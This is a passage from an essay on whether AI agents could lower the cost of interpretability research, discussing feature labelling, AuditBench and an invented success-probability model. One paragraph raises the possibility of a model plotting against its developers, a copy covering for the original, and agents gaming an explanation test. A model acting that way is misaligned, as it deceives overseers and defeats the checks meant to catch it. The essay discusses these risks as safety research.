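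### Whether automated researchers lower the cost

AI systems could change these calculations by doing much of the repetitive work of decomposition. A person who spent ten minutes on each of the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would need about 2,800 years of full-time work. Language models already label features like these, and Goodfire says it is getting promising results from using increasingly powerful agents in its own interpretability research. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't measure how much time or money the agents save.

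Automated labels are useful only if they are correct. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had a language model describe individual weights in sparse models, most of the descriptions failed their strictest test. In *AuditBench*, an AI investigator with SAE features missed a planted habit because it asked the wrong questions. More capable agents will probably do better. Even so, nobody knows what the right parts of a network are, and sparse models still take a great deal of compute to train. Automation would help with these two problems only if AI systems could also contribute new ideas.

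In the invented example, faster research means more generations of tools before the deadline. If automation allowed ten generations in six years instead of three, the chance of success would rise from 14 percent to 26 percent. No amount of extra labor could raise it above 29 percent, the probability that full decomposition is attainable at all. Quick failures would also make the case for moving on much stronger, since that probability would fall to about 4 percent if ten more generations failed.

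Automation would also reduce the human labor that the alternatives require. Agents can build datasets for probes and run behavioral tests, and they already conduct audits. Decomposition gains relative to these methods only if a lack of labor limits decomposition more than it limits them. That is plausible for labeling and checking millions of parts, but less so for deciding what counts as a part.

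An automated researcher may itself be untrustworthy. Astral Codex Ten points out the risk in asking a copy of a model whether the original is plotting against its developers. A different model might be safer but understand the original less well. Decomposition may have an advantage here, because people can check a proposed explanation without trusting the system that proposed it. They can use the explanation to replace parts of the network and see whether the behavior survives. But agents that optimize for such a test may find explanations that pass it without being right, so the test has to be strict.

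Some work done now, such as developing stricter tests and collecting small networks with known mechanisms, would make cheap automated labor more useful if it becomes available, so the prospect of that labor is not a reason to postpone all research. The commenter who described the ceiling on simple methods suggests judging ambitious research by whether it could produce useful results after ten years of effort and perhaps a great deal of AI labor, even if its present results look very limited. Google DeepMind's two-week check would rarely reveal such promise, but the field may have less than ten years.
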